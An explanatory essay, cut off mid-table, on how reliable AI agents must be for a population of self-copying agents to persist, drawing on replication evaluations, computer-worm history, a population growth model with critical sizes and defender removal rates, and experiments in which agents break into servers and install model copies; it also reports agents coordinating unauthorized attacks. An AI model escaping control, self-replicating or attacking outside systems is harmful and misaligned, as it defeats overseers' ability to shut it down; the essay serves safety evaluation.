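# How reliable AI agents must be to sustain a population of copies

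## Self-sustaining populations and what counts as an attempt

A self-sustaining population of AI agents is a group of AI systems that keeps itself running without human help. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps, such as writing and running code, using websites and renting a server. The population pays for its own computing power or seizes it, and it starts new copies to replace the ones it loses. Researchers study the possibility because such a population would be hard to switch off, since closing one server would leave the copies on other servers running. Agents fail often, and much of the disagreement about how soon such a population could exist is about how much failure it could absorb before it died out.

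The idea entered AI evaluation in 2023 under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a report from the evaluation group METR, defined this ability as the extent to which an AI system could do four things by itself: make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and supporting software on new systems, and notice when a strategy was failing and try another. The group left out stealing the weights from the developer because it wanted a standard that would still be useful after a leak.

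Researchers tested four simple agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on an early Claude, on twelve tasks that the researchers judged easier than replication itself. The agents completed the task in nine of the 48 runs, all on four of the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system. They carried out many individual steps correctly but usually failed to complete the task. In one run of more than a hundred actions, the agent had to trick a consenting student into giving up a login. It began by researching a different person with the same name and ended in a loop, clicking the wrong element on a web page. Those models are far behind today's, but the dispute about reliability starts from this pattern of correct steps and failed tasks. Because each agent tried each task only once, the study could show which tasks an agent had finished but not how often it would finish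 them.

### Copying once and lasting

An AI agent can copy itself without founding a population that lasts. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) state what a lasting population requires, using a growth model they adapted from population biology before anyone had observed such growth in AI systems. A population must add members faster than it loses them to grow, and at least as fast to hold its size. It loses members when they use up their computing budget, lose access to a machine or an account, or are detected and shut down. A population of 100 that starts five new copies in a week and loses ten members shrinks to 95, and it will die out if losses keep exceeding additions.

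Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe the same condition as a race between how fast new instances come online and how fast others take them down. They add that expected income must cover operating costs, including the computing wasted on failures and retries. Failure therefore reduces the number of new copies and raises the cost of each successful one.

Evaluators also treat the two abilities separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench test suite, list replicating onto computing power and persisting on it for long periods as separate abilities. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proposes separate tests of whether an agent can get itself running on a server, whether it can stay active there for, say, a week, and whether it goes on to create further copies.

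### Units, attempts and three kinds of reliability

Counting additions and losses requires a rule for what counts as a member. Crawley and Tanaka count active AI systems, not machines or processes. They define a unit as one running member of the population, with the model, tools, memory and computing power it needs to add others. Moving a model's files to a new machine doesn't change the count until a system running there can itself help add more. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit if they act as one system.

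The amount of data that must be copied to make a new unit depends on whether the unit carries its own weights. *Personality self-replicators* estimates that a unit that does may need roughly a terabyte. The essay focuses mainly on lighter agents, like those built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, whose identity is stored in about 50 kilobytes of text files and which run on a model hosted by a provider. Such an agent can upload itself in about a second, but the copy stops working if the provider cuts it off and it can't find another.

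An attempt is one complete try at adding a unit or earning income, from the first step to a working result. In Crawley and Tanaka's sequence for adding a unit, an agent identifies an opportunity, obtains access, software and computing power, then configures the new system and verifies that it works. An agent that completes every step except the configuration has failed the attempt.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
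|---|---|---|
| Per-attempt reliability | q | probability that one attempt by one unit succeeds |
| Yield | κ | average number of units that a successful attempt adds |
| Loss rate | μ | fraction of units that drop out during the time one attempt takes |

If units act independently, the break-even value of q, or growth threshold, is μ divided by κ.

The reliability a population needs differs from what people usually mean when they call an agent reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) starts from consistency, meaning that a reliable agent produces similar results under identical conditions. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate three measures that everyday use of the word conflates: the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (which evaluators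 call pass@k), and the chance that all k attempts succeed. A bank that uses an agent to process refunds cares about the last of these, which is the strictest. A population of agents can sustain itself even if its members fail most of the time, provided new copies are added at least as fast as existing ones are lost.

### Steps multiply, retries add up

Suppose adding a unit takes ten steps, all necessary, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs an error, it completes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In general, an agent with per-step reliability p completes n such steps with probability pⁿ.

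If the same agent can try again when it fails, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 35% and five attempts, that is 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%. The same agent is therefore 90% reliable per step, 35% reliable per attempt and 88% reliable per round of five attempts.

A population can shrink even when at least one of its units is likely to succeed in each round. If 100 units each make one attempt with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%, but the expected number of successes is only one. If each success adds one unit while ten units drop out per round, the population shrinks. Retries also take time, during which a unit may be lost. A unit that faces a 10% risk of loss during each attempt has a 41% chance of being lost before it can finish five.

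Both formulas are very sensitive to their inputs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the step formula to calculate the length of task an agent can finish half the time. It is about seven steps at 90% reliability per step, about 69 at 99%, and about 693 at 99.9%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied similar reasoning to time, measuring a task's length by how long a human needs to do it. If an agent has a constant risk of failure per minute, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The tasks it can finish 99% of the time are then about a seventieth as long as those it can finish half the time, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the length by about ten.

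Researchers have not settled whether the risk is constant. Ord has since concluded that it declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that the curves behind this conclusion cannot support it. Tasks differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that agents still finish tend to be the easy ones, so the curve flattens even if the risk within each task stays the same. Zhao's own experiments suggest the opposite of Ord's revised view. In all four experiments, which used two open reasoning models on a synthetic task, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, though longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the drop. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) likewise reports that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Sinha and colleagues traced part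 of such a decline to models' conditioning on their own earlier mistakes, though models that reason before they answer did not show the effect.

The best test of the product rule on current agents is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, each request building on the code left by the last. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests. If each request succeeded independently at that rate, 36% of chains would be flawless, and 39% had no missed requests or broken tests. But 51% of chains ended in working code, because the agents had repaired some of the damage by the last request. The product rule therefore predicts flawless runs rather well but underestimates success wherever an attempt can survive a mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding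 "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right.

The retry rule is less accurate in the same experiment. If all chains were equally hard and attempts independent, an agent that completes 51% of chains on one try should complete more than 99% of them at least once in eight. The agents managed 71%, because they kept failing on the same chains. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) explains that each problem has its own success probability, so one has to apply the retry formula to each problem and average the results, instead of applying it to the average probability. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on half of its targets and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 35%, which would give an 88% chance of at least one success in five tries if all targets were equally hard. For a randomly chosen target, the actual chance is 50%. Retrying therefore helps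 much less than it seems to when failures are correlated, meaning that they share a cause.

How much retrying helps depends on the agent. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trailed GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try but was slightly ahead, 73.6% to 72.8%, when one success in four tries was enough. More of DeepSeek's failures were on tasks it could sometimes do. Retrying also requires the agent to recognize that it has failed, and Cuadron and Gupta found that agents reviewing finished code judged it correctly only 53% of the time. This probably matters less for copying than for earning, because it is easy to notice that a new unit has not started, while work that a client will reject may look finished to the agent that did it.

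### Two answers

This arithmetic supports two answers to how reliable the agents must be. One is that a long chain of necessary steps requires near-perfect agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how small errors per step make agents that are dependable on short tasks fail almost systematically on long ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* makes the stronger claim that every model falls below any fixed reliability target if the task is long enough. On this view, retries help little, because a hundred steps with a 90% success rate each will all succeed in only about one of 38,000 attempts, and no plausible number of copies makes up for that. But the obstacle could disappear abruptly, since at 99% per step the hundred-step attempt succeeds 37% of the time.

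The other answer is that a population can tolerate frequent failure, because attempts take few resources and lost copies can be replaced. Qu and colleagues describe agents that treat each host as disposable, so the lineage persists rather than any one instance. *Personality self-replicators* adds that the variants that copy themselves best leave the most copies, so the population may get better at surviving and spreading without anyone improving it, within the limits of the underlying model.

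These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the argument from long chains is about how high q is, while the argument from replaceable copies is about how high q needs to be. Qu and colleagues partly accept both, since they also call reliability over long tasks a "central technical bottleneck". Defenders of the two arguments disagree mainly about how many steps an attempt takes, how many of its own errors an agent can repair, whether failures are independent, and whether a failed attempt does little damage or uses up scarce money and draws the attention that gets units shut down.

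The choice also changes how many skills agents seem to lack. An evaluator thinking of long chains will credit an agent only with what it does nearly every time, while one thinking of replaceable copies will credit it with anything it does occasionally. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, a Gemini model passed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight tries but passed none of them all eight times. It therefore lacks six skills by the lenient standard and all 25 by the strict one.

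## Computer worms before AI: spreading on very low success rates

Self-sustaining software populations existed before AI agents. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Each infected machine is a unit that tries to infect others until somebody restarts, repairs or disconnects it, and each try is an attempt. Nearly all attempts fail, yet some worms have spread around the world within a day and others have lasted for years.

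### Code Red

In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected web servers running Microsoft software. It picked internet addresses at random and tried the same flaw at each one. Most addresses had no machine, or had a machine without the flaw. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, tracked the outbreak mainly by watching a block of addresses covering 1/256 of the internet's address space, and counted a machine as infected once it probed at least two nonexistent machines. They found that 359,104 machines were infected in less than 14 hours on July 19, with new infections peaking at about 2,000 a minute.

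The internet's address system had about 4.3 billion addresses. If 359,000 of them led to a vulnerable server, a random probe would find an uninfected one about once in 12,000 tries at the start, and once in 24,000 tries after the worm had infected half of them. The worm could still spread at these rates because each infected machine sent about 11 probes a second, so 12,000 tries took about 18 minutes.

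The worm actually grew somewhat more slowly than this suggests. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a growth equation to the number of probes that reached one organization each hour. If *a* is the share of vulnerable servers already infected, and *K* is the number of others that one infected server finds per hour at the start, then

da/dt = Ka(1 − a).

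Growth is exponential while *a* is small and slows as uninfected servers run out. A *K* of 1.8 per hour fitted the data, which at 11 probes a second means one success in 22,000 probes. The two estimates may differ partly because Moore and colleagues counted every machine that appeared during the day, while fewer were switched on at any one moment.

A server that infects 1.8 others per hour replaces itself in 33 minutes, so the worm could grow as long as infected machines lasted longer than that on average. Most lasted much longer. Owners patched, restarted or disconnected only a few during the day, and the majority stopped probing only in the last hour before midnight, when the worm was programmed to stop. If infected machines had lasted a day on average, the growth threshold would have been one success in about 950,000 probes. More than 99.99% of Code Red's probes failed, but its success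 rate would still have been about 43 times that threshold.

Many attempts help only if the attempts differ. An earlier version of Code Red, released on July 12, had almost the same code, but a mistake gave every copy the same lists of addresses to try. New copies therefore retried machines that earlier copies had infected or failed to infect. Staniford and colleagues describe its growth as linear, and it never took over many machines. The version that spread on July 19 exploited the same flaw in the same kind of server, but each copy searched a different set of addresses.

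Patching slowed Code Red but did not stop it. Machines with wrong clocks kept the worm alive past its stop date, and it began to spread widely again on August 1. *K* had fallen to 0.7, so an infected server took 86 minutes to infect another, but Moore and colleagues still counted about 275,000 infected machines by midnight. They had also been checking a random 10,000 of the original victims each day, and found that only 32% had the patch before the worm returned, despite heavy news coverage. The share then rose to 64%.

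### Conficker and Mirai

Code Red's rapid growth is weak evidence about persistence, because the worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, is better evidence. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analyzes more than five years of logs from servers that defenders had set up at the web domains where infected machines looked for instructions. By early 2009, Microsoft had released the necessary patches, and defenders had cut off most of the infected machines from the worm's creators, who later abandoned it.

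Conficker kept spreading, and infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010. They then fell by a median of 37% a year, or by half about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years. National campaigns to clean up infected computers had no visible effect on the rate of decline.

Conficker was no longer self-sustaining in its later years, but it lasted because it lost machines slowly. A population of AI agents below its growth threshold could also take years to disappear if the copies were as hard to find and remove as Conficker infections.

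Mirai, a worm that infected routers, cameras and other household devices from August 2016, had to replace its losses much faster, because restarting a device removed the infection. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues estimated its size by counting the devices searching for new victims at the start of each hour. This avoids recounting devices whose internet addresses change, an error that can severely inflate long-term totals.

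| Time | Devices infected with Mirai |
|---|---|
| After the first 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

The number of infected devices held steady in September, probably because new infections were roughly keeping pace with restarts. This doesn't show that software can sustain itself without human help, because Mirai's operators ran the servers that installed the program on each device it found, and competing groups wrote new variants after its source code became public. One variant with a new way into home routers caused the November peak, which faded after a large internet provider patched its customers' routers.

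### The WannaCry halt

WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, began spreading on the morning of May 12, 2017, and stopped spreading the same day. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry into the attack's effects on hospitals.

Each new copy first tried to contact the same unregistered web domain and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered the domain to track the infections and learned only later that this had stopped the worm. Writing as MalwareTech in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins suggests that the check was a badly designed defense against analysts. Researchers often study malware in artificial environments where every domain seems to exist, so an answer from an unregistered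 domain would be a sign of such an environment. After Hutchins registered the domain, new copies got an answer outside those environments too, and shut down.

Machines infected before the domain was registered kept breaking into others, but the new copies shut down at once. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), from the security company where Hutchins worked, estimated that the domain had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in two weeks. By December Kryptos Logic had counted about 900 million contacts with the domain, and the monthly number was still rising. Break-ins still succeeded, but per-attempt reliability had fallen to zero because none produced a working copy. More retries could not have overcome this extreme form of correlated failure.

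The halt lasted only while the domain stayed online, and attackers repeatedly flooded its servers with traffic in the first days. It also applied only to copies that contained the check. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* describes more than 12,000 altered variants in circulation two years later, and all 2,725 that the company analyzed could bypass the check. Sophos blocked 4.3 million attempts by infected computers to spread some version of the worm in August 2019 alone. Nearly all the variants could no longer lock files, but they could still copy themselves. A shared weakness can therefore stop a population of identical copies quickly, but a few exceptions may be enough to restart it, as Code Red's machines with wrong clocks did.

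### Worms and agents compared

These worms show that a population can survive an extremely high failure rate when attempts are fast and cheap. Probes cost a worm's creator nothing because the infected servers and their connections belonged to other people. An agent's attempt may instead take a large model hours of work. The table compares a Code Red server with a hypothetical agent whose attempts each take four hours, with computing power at $2 an hour. Each success adds one unit (an infected server or a copy of the agent), and units last a week on average.

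| | Code Red server | Hypothetical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a week | 6.7 million | 42 |
| Growth threshold | 1 success in 6.7 million | 1 success in 42 (2.4%) |
| Time per new unit at 1 success in 12,000 | 18 minutes | 5.5 years |
| Computing cost per new unit at that rate | nothing | $96,000 |

The agent could fail more than 97% of the time and still sustain its population, but it would need to succeed about 160,000 times as often as the Code Red worm. It could make several attempts at once, though each would need its own computing power. An agent that seized its computing power wouldn't have to pay for it, but it would still need hours of computing time, and far fewer machines can run a large model than could run Code Red.

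Slower attempts also give defenders more time. Security researchers had obtained logs of Code Red's attacks by July 13, six days before the main outbreak, but most owners hadn't patched their servers by August 1. In the 13 days between the two outbreaks, one copy of the worm could send 12 million probes, while an agent that takes four hours per attempt could make only 78 attempts. An agent's failed attempt may also be more conspicuous than a probe to an empty address. A rejected payment or suspicious login, for instance, could lead a company to close the agent's account, and the agent may lose the resources it needs for its next try.

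Worms also failed for different reasons than agents do. Code Red's probes failed mainly because the addresses it tried had no vulnerable server behind them. When it found one, the attack seems to have worked dependably, since the worm infected most of the vulnerable servers within a day. Its success rate therefore mostly reflects how rare its targets were, and it could succeed by trying more addresses without becoming any more capable. Agents often fail through their own mistakes and, like Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents, may keep failing on the same task. An agent that cannot configure a server, for example, may fail on every server it rents.

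The famous worms are also an unrepresentative sample. Moore and colleagues mention several others from the years before Code Red that spread only to a limited extent, and the first version of Code Red barely grew. The successful worms show that very low success rates can be enough, but they don't show how often a new self-copying program would spread widely.

The comparison may understate what agents could do, because a worm's method is fixed. A worm loses each target that is patched, and it can replace those targets only if people give it a new method, as they did with Mirai. An agent might find a new method itself, and researchers have begun to test this ability with worms driven by language models. If an agent could do this reliably, patching a single flaw would slow the population's spread for a while but would not permanently reduce its supply of targets.

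## A growth model for agent populations

In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka wrote an equation for the balance between additions and losses in a population of AI agents. Their work followed an incident that year in which OpenAI's agents coordinated unauthorized attacks on outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The equation implies that if agents work alone, growth depends on each agent's reliability, not on the number of agents. If they work together, a large population might grow even though a small population of the same agents would die out.

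### Units that work alone

Suppose each of N units makes one attempt per interval, and an interval lasts as long as an average attempt. With per-attempt reliability q, yield κ and loss rate μ, the population gains κqN units and loses μN. As a share of the population, the expected growth per interval is

κq − μ.

Setting this to zero gives the growth threshold, q = μ/κ. Gains and losses are both proportional to N, so N cancels out, and ten thousand independent units need the same reliability as ten.

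If each success adds one unit (κ = 1), a population of agents that succeed only 5% of the time can grow. With losses of 2% per interval, it grows by 3% per interval and doubles in about 23 intervals, or about four days if an attempt takes four hours. A population of agents that succeed 95% of the time shrinks if every existing unit drops out in each interval, because 100 units leave only 95 successors. Starting from 100 units, the expected number falls below one after about 90 intervals.

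The threshold also depends on speed, as the comparison with Code Red showed. If half of all units disappear within a week, the threshold is about 30 times as high for agents that take a week per attempt as for agents that take four hours. A population could therefore start to grow because its members became faster, even if they became no more reliable.

### Dying out by chance

The growth equation describes an average. *Solving the stochastic dynamics of population growth* points out that such equations work poorly when a population starts small. A single agent may be shut down before its first success, even if a population of such agents gains members faster than it loses them on average.

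Biologists calculate this risk with birth-death theory, which treats each addition and each loss as a random event. In the example with 5% additions and 2% losses, the first thing that happens to a lone founder is a loss with probability 2/7 and an addition with probability 5/7. After an addition there are two units, and the population dies out only if the lines descended from both do. If s is the probability that one founder's line dies out, then

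s = 2/7 + (5/7)s².

The relevant solution is s = 0.4, the loss rate divided by the rate of additions. *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* gives the probability that the lines of all m founders die out as this ratio raised to the power m. For five founders, the probability is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

Half of the single-founder lines that die out do so within the first 16 intervals, or less than three days at four hours per attempt. If one escaped agent disappears, that is therefore weak evidence that others like it could not sustain a population. Later shortages of machines would barely change the odds of dying out. *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity of Cell Phenotype* makes this point about dividing cells, which slow down as they become crowded but are very unlikely to go extinct once they are numerous.

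At the same average growth rate, a small population is more likely to die out if its growth comes from rare, large successes than from frequent, small ones. Suppose agents succeed only 0.5% of the time but add ten units when they do. Expected growth is still 3% per interval, but a lone founder's line now has an 82% chance of dying out, and the lines of five founders have a 38% chance of all dying out.

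A population exactly at the growth threshold will eventually die out, because its size fluctuates randomly until it reaches zero. If additions and losses are each 2% per interval, a population of 100 has an even chance of lasting about 7,200 intervals, or more than three years at four hours per attempt.

### Units that work together

In Crawley and Tanaka's second version, all the units work on one joint attempt per interval, dividing up the work and sharing what they discover. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with population size N, and a success adds κ units for every existing member. Expected growth is κp(N) − μ. The threshold is still μ/κ, but a population can now reach it by getting larger.

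To estimate how p(N) rises, the authors treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that looking one step further ahead solves a fixed share of the cases that have so far failed. Each further step also multiplies the number of paths to explore, so every additional step requires more work than the one before. If the useful work grows in proportion to the number of units, the result is

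p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate measured at a tested population size N₀. The exponent β, which the authors call the collaboration gain, determines how quickly failures become rarer as the population grows. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the main example, a group of 16 units succeeds 10% of the time, the threshold is 20%, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the population removes 2.4% of the remaining failures. These small gains accumulate, and the success rate reaches the threshold at about 463 units. The table shows the growth rates if κ is 1 and losses are 20% per interval.

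| Units | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Expected growth per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −5.7% |
| 256 | 18.3% | −1.7% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,024 | 22.2% | +2.2% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. An animal population with a strong Allee effect shrinks when it is below a critical size and grows when it is above that size.

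The critical size is very sensitive to the other numbers because the formula raises a ratio of failure rates to the power 1/β, which is about 29 here. If the group of 16 succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90, and at 5% it would rise to about 2,200. If the group's success rate stayed at 10% but the threshold rose from 20% to 30%, the critical size would be about 21,000. A modest improvement in the agents or in the defenses against them could therefore change the critical size by a factor of ten or more.

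Crawley and Tanaka conclude that a laboratory cannot show a model to be safe by testing a few copies. They propose that developers increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how success changes with group size, and keep deployments below the estimated critical size, which they would re-estimate for each generation of models. This seems sensible, but tests of small groups would provide little information. In the example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises the success rate from 10% to 12.2%. An evaluator would need about 3,300 joint attempts at each size for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Comparing 16 units with 463 would take only about 200 attempts at each size, but the attempts with 463 would involve a population large enough to sustain itself.

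### Evidence that larger groups succeed more often

The authors have not measured a real population near a threshold, and they say their model does not establish whether any population is close to one. Their evidence comes from other tasks, on which each doubling of effort raises success by about the same amount. Britain's AI Security Institute found this pattern when agents could generate more text during simulated cyberattacks, and OpenAI found it when models had more computing power for mathematics problems. Neither result shows that adding agents has the same effect as giving one agent more time.

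The most direct evidence on how the number of agents affects performance comes from Microsoft Research. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on rebuilding existing programs from scratch in six hours. The agents chose their own subtasks and shared their findings, with no central controller. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the final version passed 34% of tests with one agent, 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024. Across the five hardest programs in the benchmark, the average pass rate rose from 19% with one agent to 29% with 128.

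Larger groups clearly did better, but these results support the model less than they appear to. On pandoc, each doubling of group size added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and only 1.4 points after that, so the gain may be shrinking at the sizes that matter most. The benchmark also gives partial credit. A program that passes 55% of its tests is better than one that passes 34%, but a new unit that is 55% configured cannot help add others.

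Crawley and Tanaka also fitted their formula to OpenAI's results on a security benchmark, where groups of one, four and 16 agents had to show that known software flaws were exploitable. The estimates of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other numbers from the main example, the lowest estimate implies a critical size of about 1,800 and the highest about 90. Each estimate rests on only three group sizes, and OpenAI did not report how many trials it ran. Crawley and Tanaka treat the exercise as a consistency check, and acknowledge that many other curves would fit the same points and diverge widely for larger populations.

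Nobody has published security results for groups close in size to the largest deployments. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. This shows that a developer can run a group far larger than 463, but it is little evidence of how much adding agents improves results. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that OpenAI made no single-agent run for comparison, and that its researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from group to group. The same paper reports that Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns.

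### Bottlenecks and shared blind spots

Adding agents can also make a group perform worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of teams in 260 configurations. The results ranged from an 81% improvement over a single agent, on financial analysis that the team could divide into parts, to a 70% decline, on planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones. Adding a unit involves both kinds of work. Many agents can look for opportunities at once, but configuring a new system is a sequence of dependent steps.

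The planning result may exaggerate the problem for a growing population. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, so each member of a team had less to work with, whereas each unit in the population model adds its own computing power. Agents would still need to exchange information and check one another's work, however, and they found that mistakes spread much further when nobody checked them centrally.

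Crawley and Tanaka tested how such bottlenecks would affect their example by changing the assumption that useful work grows in proportion to population size.

| Useful work as the population grows | Population sizes that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to size | above 463 |
| Rises more slowly, by 65% per doubling | above 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 units | above 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 units, then falls | 761 to 2,610 |

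In the last case, a population that passed 761 units would grow to about 2,610 and stay there, because agents in a larger one would hinder each other. The authors note that agents could avoid this by leaving some members idle or splitting into separate groups. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) gives some support for this. In groups of 256 agents, about 45% chose to sit out, and the quality of the work was no worse than with 64. But quality scores were already about 0.96 out of 1 with 64 agents, so the experiment could not have shown much benefit from adding more.

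Bottlenecks can also eliminate the critical size, so that no population grows, however large. This happens if β is below about 0.026 when useful work levels off as in the table, or below about 0.033 when it peaks and then falls. The main example's β of 0.035 is only slightly above these limits, and the security benchmark's lowest estimate, 0.025, is below both.

The formula also implies that a large enough group will almost always succeed. This is unlikely if copies of one model share the same mistakes, as Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents did when they kept failing on the same chains of requests. Suppose half of all attempts are impossible for these agents, whatever the group size. A group of 16 that succeeds 10% of the time then succeeds on 20% of the feasible half, and it would need to succeed on 40% of that half to meet the overall threshold. With the same β, the critical size rises from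 463 to about 59,000. A measurement at 16 units could not distinguish these cases, since the success rate is 10% in both.

### How much a success adds

The model's most consequential assumption is that a joint success adds κ units for every existing member. With κ at 1, one success adds 16 units to a group of 16 and 10,000 units to a group of 10,000. Crawley and Tanaka justify this by supposing that a success opens a route that every unit can use to set up new ones in parallel. This might be true if the success exploited a weakness that exists on a great many machines, but it would not be true if the success gave access to one company's servers or one account with a spending limit.

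The critical size depends on this assumption as much as on collaboration. If a success added 100 units regardless of population size, and the success rates and 20% losses stayed the same, a population of 16 would on average gain ten units per interval and lose about three, so it would grow. A population of 463 would on average gain 20 and lose 93, so it would shrink. Both would move toward a stable size of about 73, reversing the model's conclusion that large populations grow while small ones decline.

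The truth may lie between these extremes. In the model, however, doubling the population near the critical size raises the chance of success by only about a tenth. If doubling also reduced the number of units added per member by more than a tenth, larger populations would do worse than smaller ones.

The authors assume that machines, accounts and other resources remain plentiful. Scarcity would reduce yields, and they say that κ should then vary with population size. For example, κ could fall in proportion to the share of suitable machines the population already occupies, much as Code Red slowed when it ran out of uninfected servers. In that case, a population of independent agents with a 5% success rate and 2% losses would stop growing once it occupied 60% of the machines, but it would persist.

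Scarcity matters more in the collaborative example, because the population can grow only once it is large. If there were 20,000 suitable machines, only populations between about 570 and 4,800 would grow. If there were 10,000, no population would grow, because machines would become scarce before the benefits of size were large enough. The supply of machines that can run a capable model therefore affects whether a population can start growing as well as how large it can become.

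### Losses that change with population size

The model also assumes that the fraction of units lost per interval is the same at every population size. But a larger population would probably lose a larger fraction, because it would leave more evidence and give defenders a stronger reason to act. If losses rose by one percentage point for every 1,000 units, the independent agents with a 5% success rate and 2% losses would grow only until losses reached 5%, at 3,000 units. Defenders who react this way limit the population but do not eliminate it, because they do less as it shrinks.

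In the collaborative example, the same reaction can prevent growth entirely. In the table, losses start at 20% and rise by a given number of percentage points for every 1,000 units, with κ still at 1.

| Rise in losses per 1,000 units | Population sizes that grow |
|---|---|
| none | above 463 |
| 1 point | about 570 to 7,400 |
| 2 points | about 860 to 1,990 |
| 3 points | none |

Growth becomes impossible once losses rise by more than about 2.2 percentage points per 1,000 units, because success improves by only about two points each time the population doubles, while losses rise with every added unit. Defenders could therefore prevent takeoff with a removal rate that rises only modestly as the population grows, provided they noticed the population and could remove its members.

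Defenders might not be able to remove a constant share of a growing population. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once such a population was loose, no single party could enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved. It recommends that organizations limit the number of agents and their total spending before deployment, though it considers the problem to be at the limit of what those organizations can control. If defenders can remove only a fixed number of agents in each interval, the fraction removed falls as the population grows. For example, if they can remove 20 and each agent has a 5% chance of copying itself, a population of fewer than 400 would tend to shrink and a larger one would tend to grow. The population then has a critical size even though the agents act independently. Laboratory tests can measure how often agents copy themselves, but they cannot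 show whether real defenders would remove a larger or smaller share of a population as it grew.

Losses may also come all at once. The model treats an average loss of 2% the same whether defenders find units one at a time or occasionally discover a weakness that all of them share, as happened with WannaCry. A population that grows by 3% per interval becomes about 19 times as large in 100 intervals. If defenders could remove 95% of it once in that time, they would divide it by 20, leaving it slightly smaller than it began. With four-hour attempts, they would have to do this about every 17 days, each time using a weakness that the surviving units still shared.

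## Tests of models copying themselves from machine to machine

In 2026, two research groups measured how often language models can install a working model on another machine. Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, required its agents to break into the target servers first. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, left out the break-in and tested whether models small enough for household devices could do the rest. Both groups instructed their agents to spread, so the results don't show whether a model would try to do so unprompted.

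### Breaking in and copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,000 experiments by Palisade. In each run, an agent started on one machine, and a web server with a deliberate security flaw ran on another. A single prompt told the agent to break into the server and install a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent, and nobody helped after that. The run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a request.

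Four of the models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Each tried to copy its own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not do this because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Some agents refused the task, so the table gives success rates on the first server with and without the runs that ended in refusal.

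| Model | Working copies | Without refusals | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 16% of 37 | 14% of 43 |
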